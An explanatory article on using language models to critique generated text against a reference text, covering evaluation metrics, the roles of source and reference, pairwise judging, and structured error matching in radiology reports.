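# Using a language model to critique generated text against a reference and suggest fixes

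## What a reference-based critique is and what it is used for

A reference-based critique is a written list of the faults in a text, found by comparing it with a second text that people already accept as good for the same task. It usually suggests fixes as well. A teacher writes this kind of critique when marking an essay against a sample answer. In recent years researchers have used language models, the programs behind chatbots, to write these critiques. The text being critiqued is usually written by a model too. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, note that experts needed substantial effort to mark up collections of a few thousand texts, a quantity that a working system can produce in seconds.

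Suppose a local newspaper reports that the town council will close the public swimming pool from March to September while builders replace the roof at a cost of £2 million. An editor summarizes the article as "The council voted to close the pool for repairs." A language model writes "The council voted to close the pool for good." The model's sentence is the candidate text, and the editor's is the reference text. The article is the source, the material the candidate must be consistent with. In other tasks, the source might be a set of retrieved documents or just the instruction the writer was following.

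The critic is the model that reads the candidate and writes the critique. Given only the editor's sentence, it could propose replacing "for good" with "for repairs", but it would need the article to propose "until September". A judge gives a verdict, a score or a preference, with or without reasons. One model often does both jobs, so researchers use "critic" and "judge" loosely. The reviser, a model or a person, changes the candidate in response to the critique. A checker is an ordinary program, not a language model, that tests a text by fixed rules, such as whether a summary stays under sixty words.

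### Counting right and wrong complaints

A longer candidate might have ten sentences, four of them faulty. A critic complains about five sentences; three of the complaints are right and two are false alarms. The critique's precision is the share of its complaints that are right, which is three out of five, or 60%. Its recall is the share of the real faults that it finds, which is three out of four, or 75%.

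A critic can get perfect recall by flagging every sentence. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the share of faulty items that the critic flags and the share of sound items that it leaves unflagged. In the example, the critic flags three of the four faulty sentences and leaves four of the six sound ones unflagged, so its balanced accuracy is (0.75 + 0.67) / 2, or about 0.71. A critic that flags everything or nothing scores 0.5, the same as random guessing would on average.

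A critic can catch most errors and still do little better than chance. Kumar and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as a critic on FRANK, a collection of news summaries with each sentence labeled as factually correct or not, without giving it the article or a reference. It flagged 93% of the wrong sentences but also 80% of the correct ones, so its balanced accuracy was 0.565, where chance is 0.5.

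### Three kinds of reference

Some tasks have a single right answer, such as an arithmetic problem, where any candidate with a different final number is wrong. A checker can often compare a candidate with the right answer without a critic. A judge also gains a lot from having that answer as a reference. Kumar and colleagues ran an exploratory test on HaluEval QA, a set of questions with correct and false answers. A judge that saw only the question and the answer under review reached a balanced accuracy of 0.645, and adding the reference answer raised this to 0.919. They point out that part of the gain is mechanical, since a correct answer repeats the reference and is easy for the judge to recognize.

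With most writing, the reference is one of many possible good texts. Ten editors would summarise the pool story in ten ways, and only some would mention the £2 million. A difference between candidate and reference is therefore a reason to look more closely, but it may not be a fault. When Kumar and colleagues gave the critic FRANK's human-written reference summaries in place of the articles, its balanced accuracy was 0.552, no better than the 0.565 it scored with neither summaries nor articles. They attribute this to the critic treating a true sentence as unsupported whenever the reference leaves its content out. This result comes from one model and one collection, but the explanation fits any task where good writers would include different things.

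A reference can also be a sample of an author's style. If it is about a different subject, its facts are irrelevant, and the critic should look at vocabulary, sentence length, tone and the order in which the author introduces things. A critic that treats such a sample as a source of facts could easily fault a candidate for lacking details that belong to a different story.

*RAVEL* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this third use. To build a test of editing, it sets a model's draft beside an "Ideal Reference", a passage that a professional writer wrote for the same place in the text. The critic is prompted to diagnose the draft's wording, logical tension and emotional insight, and to advise on rewriting, in 300 words at most. It may not mention the reference, so the advice has to make sense to someone who has only the draft. Because the reference covers the same content as the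 draft, it is also just one of many possible good versions, and the critic has to work out which differences are stylistic.

A reference can also be challenged. In blind comparisons, Feng and colleagues found that a model's version beat the professional's in 10.5% of cases, and in those cases they made the model's version the new reference. For *CRITIQUELLM*, Ke, Wen and colleagues (2023) started with answers from GPT-4, which was OpenAI's best model at the time, checked them by hand, revised them where necessary and used them as references.

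### From overlap scores to written critiques

For many years the standard way to compare a candidate with a reference was to count the words they share. Papineni and colleagues introduced BLEU in 2002, and it became the usual score for machine translation. It measures how many of the candidate's words and short word sequences also occur in the reference. ROUGE, Lin's 2004 measure for summaries, mainly measures the reverse, how much of the reference appears in the candidate. Both are quick to run and need little compute, and anyone can see how the scores are calculated.

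Word-overlap scores can also easily rank a wrong sentence above an accurate one. "The council voted to close the pool for good" is wrong but shares eight of its nine words with the editor's sentence. "Councillors agreed to shut the baths while builders fix the roof" is accurate but shares only three of its eleven. *LLM as a Meta-Judge* (2026) reports a correlation of about 0.4 between word-overlap scores and human judgements of summaries, where 1 would be a perfect match. Measures trained on human ratings exceed 0.9 for translation between well-resourced languages.

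Overlap metrics work better when the reference determines most of what a good answer must contain. In *BenGER* (2026), a test of legal reasoning in German law, BLEU and ROUGE correlated at about 0.7 with human grades for 45 solutions. The graders used a rubric based on the same reference solution, so some agreement was to be expected. Controlling for solution length weakened the correlation but did not eliminate it.

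Researchers still use overlap scores. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, analysed 3,334 papers on text generation from 2020 to 2025 and found that 81.5% of those on machine translation used BLEU. The share of papers using a language model as a judge rose from under 1% before 2023 to 46% in 2025, overtaking the share using human evaluation. Only 16% of the 2025 papers checked their model judge against human judgments.

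An overlap score can show that a candidate is 30% like the reference, but not which sentence to change. Critics that describe the faults in words began to fill this gap in 2022, when Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained models at OpenAI to criticise summaries, in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. In one of their examples, the task is to describe the setting of a story about a quiet king called Steve. The candidate places it in a medieval kingdom. According to the critique, the answer should mention that the setting is a video game, and the revised answer adds Minecraft. Saunders and colleagues also distinguished revising an answer using a critique from revising it without one, two tasks that are easily confused.

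In *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), a single model writes a draft, comments on it, revises it, and repeats the last two steps up to four times, with no extra training. The prompts include examples of feedback that names particular phrases and proposes a concrete change. For example, for a program that adds the numbers from 1 to N in a loop, the feedback is that the loop is slow and could be replaced with the formula N(N+1)/2. The average gain across seven tasks was about 20 percentage points. GPT-4's preference score for dialogue replies rose from 25.4% to 74.6%.

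In mathematics, GPT-4's accuracy rose only from 92.9% to 93.1% when it revised its answers using its own feedback. ChatGPT's feedback on its own solutions was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases. Gains exceeded five points when an external source could identify the wrong answers. Madaan and colleagues concluded that the main difficulty was finding the error.

A few months later, *Shepherd* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) trained a small model at Meta solely to write critiques. Much of its training material came from Stack Exchange and Reddit, where people correct one another's answers. If someone edited their answer after being corrected, the team took the edit as one sign that the correction was sound. They also paid expert annotators to write feedback, and gave them a context (the source), a correct output (the reference) and a candidate output. They included the correct output to make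 errors easier to spot. The trained model received only the question and the answer, without a reference. People comparing its critiques with ChatGPT's rated the two about equal.

In October 2023, Huang, Chen and colleagues challenged this optimism in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. They tested models that reviewed their own reasoning with no outside information, and found that accuracy fell. GPT-3.5 dropped from 75.8% to 38.1% on a multiple-choice test of common sense after one round of review, and GPT-4 dropped from 95.5% to 89.0% on school arithmetic problems after two. The models could not tell which of their answers were right, so they changed many right answers to wrong ones.

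Earlier studies had reported gains on the same tests. Huang and colleagues traced these gains to the experimenters' use of the correct answers to stop the loop as soon as the model got a question right. Under that rule, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.8% to 89.7% on the common-sense test. The rise is not very surprising, because a model that retries only when it is wrong cannot change a correct answer to a wrong one.

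They also re-examined one of the *Self-Refine* tasks, in which the model must fit a long list of given concepts into its text. The original first prompt was less informative than the feedback prompt. When the first prompt included fuller instructions, the first draft scored 81.8, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1. Some of the apparent benefit of feedback therefore came from instructions that the original first prompt had left out.

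These results come from 2023 models and concern reasoning, where *Self-Refine* also found almost no gain. The two papers disagree less about open-ended writing than their titles suggest. The dispute showed that the source of the feedback matters, and a reference text is one way to bring in outside information. Huang and colleagues objected to relying on correct answers because anyone who already has the answer has little need for a model to produce it. This is a strong objection to using a single-answer reference to repair a text. It is weaker when the reference is a sample of style, or when the purpose is to grade a model or to train it on old problems so that it does better on new ones.

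### Repairing, grading, checking and training

The most direct use of a critique is repair, in which the critic lists the faults and a reviser fixes them. The result depends heavily on how much the reviser is allowed to change. *EnGRICH* (2026), a study of critiques written by people, uses a very strict prompt that lets the reviser change only what the critique specifies. Where the critique marks something as factually wrong, the reviser may replace that piece of information but add nothing around it.

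In grading, a critique gives the reasons for a score. Ke and colleagues define it as a rating with an explanation to support it. In their tests, GPT-4's scores for individual answers correlated with human scores at 0.629 with a reference and 0.523 without one. On FRANK, however, a reference summary brought no improvement. Part of the reason may be that Ke and colleagues used eight categories of request and asked for one score per answer, whereas the FRANK critic had to pass or fail each sentence, and a sentence can easily be true without appearing in the reference.

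A critique can also help a person check a text. Saunders and colleagues found that people caught about 50% more faults in summaries when they could consult a model's critiques. A false alarm does less harm here than in automatic repair, as long as the person rejects it.

Finally, developers can use critiques to train a model. *CRITICEVAL* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the common method, in which a critic scores the model's responses and developers train the model to produce more like the better ones. The critic's errors do more lasting damage in this use because they affect what the model writes from then on.

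All four uses need correct complaints. Repair and training need more, because a correct complaint can still lead to a worse text. A critic might rightly point out that the pool summary omits the cost, and the reviser might then add a wrong figure, such as £2 billion. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) scores critiques on whether they are grounded in the actual text and, separately, on whether a reviser can act on them directly. It also rates how well the revised text carries out the critique, though a reviser can carry out a bad critique faithfully. Kumar and colleagues (2026) found that, on two of three collections, texts got worse after a model revised them on the advice of a critic that could not see the material the texts had to conform to. Anyone who uses a critique therefore needs to know both whether its complaints are right and whether acting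 on them improves the text.

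## Choosing what the critic sees: the reference, the source or both

A critic cannot find a fault if the evidence for it is in a document the critic was not given. Kumar and colleagues give an example from RAGTruth, a collection of answers that language models wrote from retrieved passages and in which people marked the errors. A user asked what it costs on average to add a second floor to a house. The system retrieved three passages and replied that the cost could not be determined from them. The annotators marked this reply as contradicting the passages. A critic given only the reply found nothing wrong in any of three attempts. When it was also given the passages, it objected that the first passage gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot, potentially up to $500.

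The reply would have been correct if the passages had said nothing about cost. A critic that reads only the reply gets the same input in both situations, so it cannot tell whether the reply is correct. A more capable model has the same problem. It can use what it learned in training to reject a claim that Lyon is the capital of France, but it cannot work out from general knowledge what three particular passages contain.

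### What the source adds

Kumar and colleagues, at the company Hosho, measured how much this matters on seven public datasets, covering tasks such as question answering, summarisation, translation and instruction following. In the basic experiment, the same model reviewed each text twice with the same prompt, once without the source (the blind critic) and once with it (the informed critic). Their main critic was Gemini 2.5 Flash, and they repeated some tests with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

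Before most of the runs, they wrote down 83 predictions, each with a pass mark. They tested 81, of which 32 met their mark and 50 went in the predicted direction. Most of the failures were numerical predictions derived from a theory of control systems, while the broad contrasts between blind and informed critics mostly held. They kept the predictions in a private repository, so outsiders cannot confirm the dates.

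On 1,100 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document, the three models reached balanced accuracies between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. The most expensive model cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but without the document its balanced accuracy was at most 0.022 higher. Three models are too few to show how accurate a critic can be without the document, but supplying the missing document is clearly a better first step than switching to a stronger model.

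Much of the benefit comes from fewer false alarms. Across those 1,100 claims, the share of supported claims that the critic wrongly flagged fell from 43% to 15%. Whether an informed critic also finds more errors depends on how detections are counted. On RAGTruth, Kumar and colleagues first had a small language model decide whether each complaint identified a marked error, and by that measure the source raised recall from 65% to 91%. When they instead counted any complaint that quoted enough of the marked text, the blind critic scored slightly higher, at 95% against 92%, because it quoted so much of each answer that it covered nearly every error without necessarily explaining what was wrong.

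Having the critic check the answer for internal contradictions did not make up for the missing source. It cut false alarms from 12.4 to 4.3 per sound answer, but recall also fell, from 65% to 30%. The answers usually had no internal contradictions but were inconsistent with the passages.

The source does not always help. It raised balanced accuracy only from 0.614 to 0.639 on dialogue and from 0.689 to 0.700 on summaries of long documents. It lowered recall by 7 points on translations from English into German and by 11 points on translations from English into Russian. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the source sentence drew the critic's attention to the meaning of the translation, which was in a language the critic reads less well than English. Across 49 categories of error, the source lowered recall by an average of 0.10 where the evidence was entirely in the candidate, as with a grammatical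 mistake, and raised it by an average of 0.21 where the evidence was entirely outside the candidate. A critic that only checks grammar may therefore do better without the source.

### Adding a reference

Many people who want a critique already have a reference, and it is usually much shorter than the source, so it would be convenient if the reference could replace the source. Kumar and colleagues tested this on 632 sentences from the FRANK news summaries and on HaluEval's single-answer questions, where the source is a short passage of supporting knowledge.

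| What the critic saw | FRANK: balanced accuracy | FRANK: wrong sentences flagged | FRANK: correct sentences flagged | HaluEval: balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.565 | 93% | 80% | 0.645 |
| Source only | 0.769 | 84% | 31% | 0.852 |
| Reference only | 0.552 | 95% | 85% | 0.919 |
| Both | 0.618 | 93% | 70% | 0.90 |

The most surprising result is in the last row for FRANK, where a critic that had the article did much worse when it was also given a correct summary as a reference. It found more of the errors but flagged more than twice as many correct sentences. Giving the critic the article had raised precision from 0.544 to 0.739, and adding the reference lowered it to 0.579.

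When the critic saw both the reference and the article, it apparently still treated true sentences as unsupported because the reference left out their content, even though the article supported them. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the critic relies on the reference because comparing two short summaries is easier than searching an article for the relevant passage, but they did not test this directly.

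The result held up in three runs, but it comes from one dataset and one model. The prompts differed only in the added material. A critic clearly instructed to check facts only against the article might have avoided some of the damage.

On HaluEval, the judge did better with the reference than with the source (the supporting knowledge), partly because correct answers repeat the reference. Comparing only the share of wrong answers caught is fairer, and it shows a small advantage, with 88% caught using the reference and 85% using the source. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) also reports that judges are significantly more accurate when they can compare a free-form answer with a reference answer.

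Translation falls between these cases. A sentence has many good translations, but they should all convey the same content, so a reference translation does not leave out facts the way a summary does. False alarms of the FRANK kind should therefore be rarer. In *Culture-Aware Machine Translation in Large Language Models* (2026), adding reference translations brought a model's ranking of translations slightly closer to people's ranking on all five qualities tested. The largest gain was in fidelity, where the rank correlation rose from 0.41 to 0.46. The references helped partly because they contained good translations of culture-specific terms. *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (2026) reports only small and inconsistent changes from adding a reference to a judge that already had the source.

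A critic given both the source and the reference may still rely on the wrong one. *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* (2026) proposes the stricter condition that a judgement of accuracy counts as grounded in the source only if the source overrides the reference when they conflict. The FRANK critic given both texts often did not meet this condition, because it flagged sentences that the article supported.

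### Choosing the better of two texts

References can help a judge even when many outputs are acceptable, although the FRANK result might suggest withholding them in such cases. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, found that they helped on a different task. They gave 11 openly available models an instruction and two responses, and asked which response was better. People had already judged the same 1,385 pairs. The pairs came from five datasets that included general instructions, conversations and summaries. Each model judged every pair twice, with the order swapped, because judges can favour whichever response comes first. GPT-4o, a stronger model than any of the 11, wrote most of the references.

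The judges agreed with people 73.7% of the time on average without references, and 79.1% of the time with references and the best prompt. Earlier prompts that included a reference but gave less guidance on using it reached 74.0% and 74.8%, about two points higher than the same prompts without one. Most of the gain therefore depended on the instructions for using the reference.

The best prompt, RefEval, describes the reference as an effective and factually correct response. The judge must work out how the reference succeeds, check each candidate's facts against it, and consider how closely each candidate matches it. The judge must also check that each candidate follows the original instruction precisely and is no longer than necessary. It then answers only with the label of the better response.

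The second prompt, RefMatch, focuses on similarity to the reference. The judge identifies which of the reference's features are essential for the instruction, then decides which candidate is closer to the reference. Shared words or formatting do not count as a match if the candidate fails to follow the instruction. RefMatch reached 77.7%. Both prompts tell the judge to discourage content that goes beyond the reference.

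Weaker judges gained most from references. Agreement rose from 61.2% to 69.6% for Mistral 7B but only from 85.6% to 85.9% for Llama 3.1 70B, and it fell by almost one percentage point for Qwen 2.5 14B. One plausible reason is that a reference from a stronger model gives a weak judge knowledge it lacks. GPT-4o gained little from references it had written itself, rising from 86.8% to 87.6%.

Shi and colleagues also had an expert improve 23 of GPT-4o's references, after which its accuracy on a set of deliberately misleading pairs rose from 86.8% to 88.4%. This is weaker evidence than it looks because all 23 came from cases where GPT-4o had previously chosen wrongly, so its score on those cases could hardly fall.

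Using several references, which can cover different ways of writing a good response, improved accuracy only slightly. With five references from different models and a majority vote, average accuracy was 82.3%, compared with 81.4% for a single reference, but this required five times as many judgements.

### Why choosing and fault-finding can come apart

Suppose a judge gives each text a score equal to its quality, q, minus a penalty, p, for content that is absent from the reference. When the judge compares texts A and B, the difference between their scores is

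(q_A − q_B) − (p_A − p_B).

If both texts go beyond the reference to a similar extent, the penalties cancel and the judge can still choose correctly. A critic looking for faults in one text instead compares q − p with a fixed standard, so a large enough penalty will put a good sentence below that standard.

The editor's reference summary was "The council voted to close the pool for repairs." One candidate correctly adds that the pool will be closed from March to September, and the other wrongly adds that it will be closed for good. Neither detail is in the reference, so a critic could flag both and be right only about the second. A judge that has to choose between the candidates would probably still prefer the first, because closing the pool for good conflicts with closing it for repairs.

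An experiment on physics marking shows the same separation. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) had five models mark 1,151 answers to school and university questions, first without a solution, then with the correct one, and then with a deliberately corrupted one. The corruptions included flipping a sign and multiplying a number by ten. The average error of the combined marks was 12.7% of the available marks without a solution, 8.3% with the correct one and 31.6% with the corrupted one. The models' ranking of the answers changed much less. Its correlation with the human ranking was 0.849 without a solution and 0.772 with the corrupted one, where 1 would mean the same order.

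The false solutions made the models mark correct answers far too harshly, but the models could still usually tell better answers from worse ones. They deferred to the false solutions partly because the prompt had told them to compare each answer with the solution and be strict. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026), however, describes judges that disregard a reference when it conflicts with what they learned in training.

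This also helps to explain why references improved GPT-4's scores in Ke and colleagues' tests but did not help the FRANK critic. Ke and colleagues measured correlation with human scores, which does not change if a judge is uniformly too harsh. Shi and colleagues also had their judges score one response at a time, and references raised average accuracy from 67.8% to 73.6%. But they counted a success when the response that people preferred got the higher score, so a uniform penalty would have cancelled out there too.

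However, the penalties cancel only if they are similar, and a judge may still prefer the worse text because it includes the same details as the reference. The two studies also differ in other ways. Shi and colleagues always showed the instruction, which for many of their tasks is the source. They also compared whole responses, while Kumar and colleagues tested individual sentences for factual errors. Neither team had the same judge do both jobs on the same texts, which would be the obvious way to settle the question.

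The instruction to discourage content beyond the reference may help a judge choose the more focused of two responses. In a critic's prompt, the same instruction would lead the critic to object to every true detail that the reference omits.

### Which reference to show, and for what

If a task has a single right answer, the critic should see it. A match is strong evidence that the candidate is correct, but a mismatch may only mean that the reference is incomplete. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) found that, across 624 answers to factual questions, a judge using only the reference answers accepted 5 wrong answers and rejected 66 correct ones. Most of the wrong rejections happened because the reference did not list every acceptable answer.

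FactForm is a grader that accepts an answer if it matches a reference and contains no serious factual error, and otherwise consults a short note based on Wikipedia. It prepares the note from the question alone, so the answer being graded cannot influence which evidence it finds. On 384 new answers, FactForm penalized correct answers by an average of 0.082 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.198 for the best judge that used only references. It was also more lenient with wrong answers, giving them an average score of 0.073, compared with 0.027 from that judge. The extra evidence is worth having if rejecting correct answers is a bigger problem than accepting wrong ones, as it usually is when a reviser acts on the complaints.

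When the reference is one of many good versions, the critic should check facts against the source and leave the reference out of that step. A reference can still show what a good writer chose to include, or how they ordered it. It seems safer to ask about those things in a separate prompt, so that the critic doesn't call a claim false just because the reference omits it. This follows from the FRANK result, but Kumar and colleagues did not test it. For choosing between several candidates, a reference with RefEval-style instructions is probably a good choice, especially with a weaker judge.

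When the reference is a sample of style, the critic needs the source or instruction for the candidate's own subject, and a clear statement that the sample shows only how to write. The closest evidence, from essay marking, is discouraging. Yeadon and colleagues gave their models human-marked essays as examples of different standards. The models' average mark rose from 52.4 to 64.0 out of 100, close to the human average of 66.3, but their ranking of the essays still barely correlated with the human ranking. The models may have learned the typical level of marks without learning to tell better essays from worse ones. However, the human markers also barely agreed with one another, with an average correlation of 0.054, so the experiment could not have shown much ranking skill even if the models had it.

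If there is no reference, the judge can answer the question first and use its own answer as the reference. Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested this with 11 models in *Do Before You Judge*. On MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, the method improved judgements only for models that answered more than half of the questions correctly. They expect this threshold to vary between tasks. A judge that gets the question wrong may reject a correct answer because it doesn't match its own.

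A judge that sees the question may form its own answer without being asked to, and compare the candidate with that. Kumar and colleagues suggest this as the reason for a result on HaluEval. They expected a blind judge to do better with the question, but its balanced accuracy was 0.645 with the question and 0.790 without it. The judge rejected 54% of correct answers with the question and 20% without it. The two prompts also differed in wording, so their explanation is only a possible one.

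### How much of the source to show

The critic needs the source the candidate was written from, not just a similar one. When Kumar and colleagues replaced the RAGTruth passages with passages from another question, false alarms rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per sound answer, compared with 7.5 for the correct passages. Recall also rose, from 61% to 76%, apparently because the critic made more complaints overall and some of the extra ones identified real errors.

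Irrelevant material does less harm when the correct source is also included. Adding two to ten unrelated documents lowered recall by 2 to 5 points. Retrieving too much is therefore a smaller problem than missing the right passage.

The critic may not need the whole source. On 166 RAGTruth answers, Kumar and colleagues kept only the three source sentences closest to each claim, which came to 11% of the text. Recall was 90.8%, compared with 92.7% with the full source. False alarms rose slightly, from 3.36 to 3.73 per sound answer, so the method failed the test they had set. When they removed the closest sentences and kept the other 89% of the text, false alarms nearly tripled.

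This was a single run on question answering, where the evidence for a claim is often in one place. Selecting sentences did not help with summaries of long documents, where balanced accuracy was 0.680 with selection and 0.692 without it. A summary may combine points from several parts of a document, and a search for the nearest sentences can easily miss some of them. Balanced accuracy also fell, from 0.700 to 0.665, when the critic was asked to restate the document before judging, even though most of the restatements were accurate.

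An easier improvement is to number the sentences in the source and require the critic to cite one for each complaint. On the 166 answers, this reduced false alarms from 3.36 to 2.88 per sound answer and lowered recall by only half a point. The citations also make the complaints easy for a person to check.

The critic also needs criteria for what counts as a fault. Kumar and colleagues tested every combination of showing or withholding the question, the source and a list of requirements. Averaged over these combinations, only the source raised recall, while the list of requirements removed the most false alarms, about 3.6 per sound answer. The question improved neither measure. A detailed list of requirements can also add false alarms, though. On a test of instruction following, a list of 25 types of requirement raised recall by 7.7 points and the false-alarm rate by 19.

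## Comparing the two texts point by point

Once a critic has the right material, it has to find where the candidate and the reference differ, and decide which of the differences are faults. Most methods follow some version of this procedure:

1. Choose the dimensions to compare, such as facts, places, amounts and certainty.
2. Split both texts into small claims that can each be right or wrong independently.
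3. Pair the claims that are about the same thing.
4. Label each mismatch. A claim may be missing from the candidate, added to it, contradicted, misplaced or wrong in degree.
5. Rate how serious each mismatch is.

Radiology is the best place to see how well this works. A radiologist examines a scan and writes a short report of the findings. Models can now draft these reports from the scan, and researchers compare the drafts with the radiologist's report. The critic usually gets only the two reports, not the scan. Radiologists have marked the errors in more than 1,300 candidate reports across four datasets, so researchers can check a critic's error count against an expert's.

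### Early error reports

*INSTRUCTSCORE* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) was an early system for listing errors in a fixed format, whereas earlier trained measures gave only a number. It uses a small model trained to compare a candidate text, often a translation, with a reference. The model gives each error's location and type, rates it major or minor, and explains it. Each major error subtracts five points and each minor error subtracts one, so a sentence with two major errors and one minor error scores −11.

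For each training example, the team gave GPT-4 a correct sentence and asked for a set number of errors of particular types and severities. GPT-4 then wrote a faulty version and explained each error. In one published sample, it replaced "overwhelming the reader" with "making the reader bored". It labeled this a grammar error, as the prompt required, but its explanation describes the change in meaning.

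Xu and colleagues list ten ways an error report can go wrong, including a mismatch between type and explanation. A report can also list the same error twice, or describe something that isn't an error. In another of their examples, the model flagged the phrase "whole family loves reading" as an error in the translation, but the phrase appeared only in the reference. An ordinary program can catch this mistake by searching the translation for the quoted words, but most of the others require judgement.

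*GREEN* (2024) brought the error report to radiology. GPT-4 compared pairs of reports, and its analyses became training material for a smaller model that gives a score and a written summary of the errors. The model sorts errors into six categories, which Bologna, Wilkens and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation across Modalities*, list as follows:

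- a finding that the reference does not contain
- a missing finding
- a finding in the wrong place
- a finding with the wrong severity
- a comparison with an earlier scan that the reference does not make
- a missing change since an earlier scan

GREEN counts clinically significant and insignificant errors separately within each category. It has no category for contradictions, so if the reference contains "fluid in the lungs" and the candidate contains "no fluid in the lungs," the error presumably counts as a missing finding.

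### Matching findings one by one

GREEN reads both reports and lists the errors in a single pass. Corbière, Machado and colleagues (2026) object that nobody can check how such a list was produced, because its errors are not tied to particular sentences. Their method, RadMatch, therefore compares the reports in separate steps and stores the result of each.

A model first reads each report separately and lists its findings. A finding is the smallest part of a report that could have a clinical consequence, so "small right and moderate left pleural effusions" (fluid around both lungs) counts as two findings. The model rates each finding as critical, urgent, notable or routine, and everything above routine counts as significant. A statement that something is absent can also be critical. If a doctor ordered the scan to look for a blood clot in the lungs, leaving out "no pulmonary embolism" is a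 critical omission.

A second prompt pairs findings about the same organ and the same abnormality, however they are worded. One finding can pair with several, so "bilateral effusions" in the reference matches separate left and right effusions in the candidate. Findings that contradict each other also form a pair. If the reference reports fluid in the lungs and the candidate reports none, this counts as one contradiction, whereas a stricter matching rule would count a missing finding and an added one. A program then checks that every finding is either in a pair or on the unmatched list, and repeats the prompt if any is in neither.

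Finally, RadMatch compares each pair on ten attributes, including location, side, severity, certainty and measurements. Fixed rules handle the simpler ones. For example, a size difference needs attention only if it exceeds 20% and is at least 2 mm. The model grades the attributes that depend on wording. A difference is major if it would change the patient's care, and minor if the candidate is partly right.

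RadMatch treats anything the reference leaves out as absent, so it counts an abnormality that appears only in the candidate as an error. The same assumption misled the critic on the FRANK news summaries. It is safer here because a radiology report should cover everything important, but a radiologist can still leave out a real finding. RadMatch reduces wrong penalties with rules about what a report may include or omit. A candidate can add a statement that something is normal, or leave out a routine one, without penalty, because hospitals differ in how many of these statements they include.

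### A worked example

Suppose a radiologist's report has five findings, and two candidates have five findings each:

| Reference | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid around the right lung | Fluid around the left lung | Same |
| 9 mm nodule in the left lung | Missing | Same |
| Mildly enlarged heart | Same | Same |
| Old healed fracture of a left rib | Same | Old healed fracture of a right rib |
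| Mild wear in the spine | Same | Missing |
| No corresponding finding | Pneumonia in the right lung | Small calcified scar in the right lung |

Each candidate has three findings that match the reference, one that is on the wrong side, and one that is invented. Each also misses one finding from the reference.

Precision and recall here measure the candidate, not the critique. Precision is the share of the candidate's findings that match the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's findings that the candidate conveys. In a strict count, findings match only if the details are right. Three of the candidate's five findings match three of the reference's five, so precision and recall are both 3/5, or 60%. A lenient count also includes the finding that gives the wrong side, because the candidate does report the fluid or the fracture. This raises both figures to 4/5, or 80%.

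The two candidates get the same score by either count, but Candidate A is far more dangerous. A doctor relying on it might try to drain fluid from the wrong side of the chest, treat a pneumonia that doesn't exist, and fail to follow up a nodule that could be cancer. Candidate B's mistakes probably wouldn't change the patient's care.

Suppose the fluid, the nodule, the enlarged heart and the pneumonia are significant and the other findings are routine. Candidate A then has three significant errors and Candidate B has none. The reference contains three significant findings, and Candidate A conveys only the enlarged heart correctly, so its recall on significant findings is 33%. Candidate A also reports three significant findings, and only the enlarged heart is correct, so its precision is 33% too. Candidate B gets 100% on both. With InstructScore's weights, Candidate A would score −15 and Candidate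 B −3.

RadMatch would count only two errors in total for Candidate B. It treats a wrong side as a minor difference when both findings are routine, so the rib fracture still counts as conveyed. A fixed choice between strict and lenient matching cannot make this exception, because the same kind of mistake matters for the fluid but hardly for the old fracture.

### Agreement with radiologists

Corbière and colleagues compared RadMatch's error counts with radiologists' counts, using Google's openly available Gemma 4 31B as the model. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is roughly the share of report pairs that two counts rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

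| Dataset and errors counted | RadMatch | Same model, one prompt | Best earlier method | Radiologists with one another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReXVal (chest X-ray), all | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| RadEvalExpert (chest X-ray), significant | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.23 | Not reported |
| RadPref (chest X-ray), all | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.89 |
| RadPref (chest X-ray), significant | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
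| MetricEval-BodyCT (chest and abdomen CT), all | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| MetricEval-BodyCT (chest and abdomen CT), significant | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.40 |

RadMatch agrees with radiologists more closely than any earlier method does in every row. Its agreement with radiologists is close to their agreement with one another on ReXVal, and slightly exceeds it for significant errors on body CT. In the other three rows that allow this comparison, RadMatch's agreement is 0.11 to 0.16 lower than the radiologists'.

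The body CT result depends as much on the radiologists as on RadMatch. They agreed fairly well on how many errors a report contained (0.69) but much less on how many were significant (0.40), so 0.40 is easy to match. A model made the candidate reports in this dataset by inserting errors, all intended to be significant, into copies of real reports. The radiologists, who did not know which errors had been inserted, rated only 29% of the errors they found as significant. An invented finding, for example, was often harmless.

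ReXVal, which many earlier studies relied on, is also an easier test than it appears. Its candidates are reports about other patients, so many of the errors are large. A candidate's word count alone has a correlation of 0.59 with the radiologists' error count, not far below the 0.65 of the best earlier method. On the other datasets, the correlation for word count is at most 0.24. This may partly explain why Bologna and colleagues found that CRIMSON and FineRadScore, two methods with strong results on ReXVal, did worse than GREEN on two broader datasets.

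RadMatch's lead on RadEvalExpert is partly due to differences between patients. Some scans are harder to describe and lead to more errors in every candidate, so a method gets credit for recognizing a hard scan. When Corbière and colleagues compared only candidates for the same scan, RadMatch's lead over CRIMSON shrank from 0.27 to 0.10.

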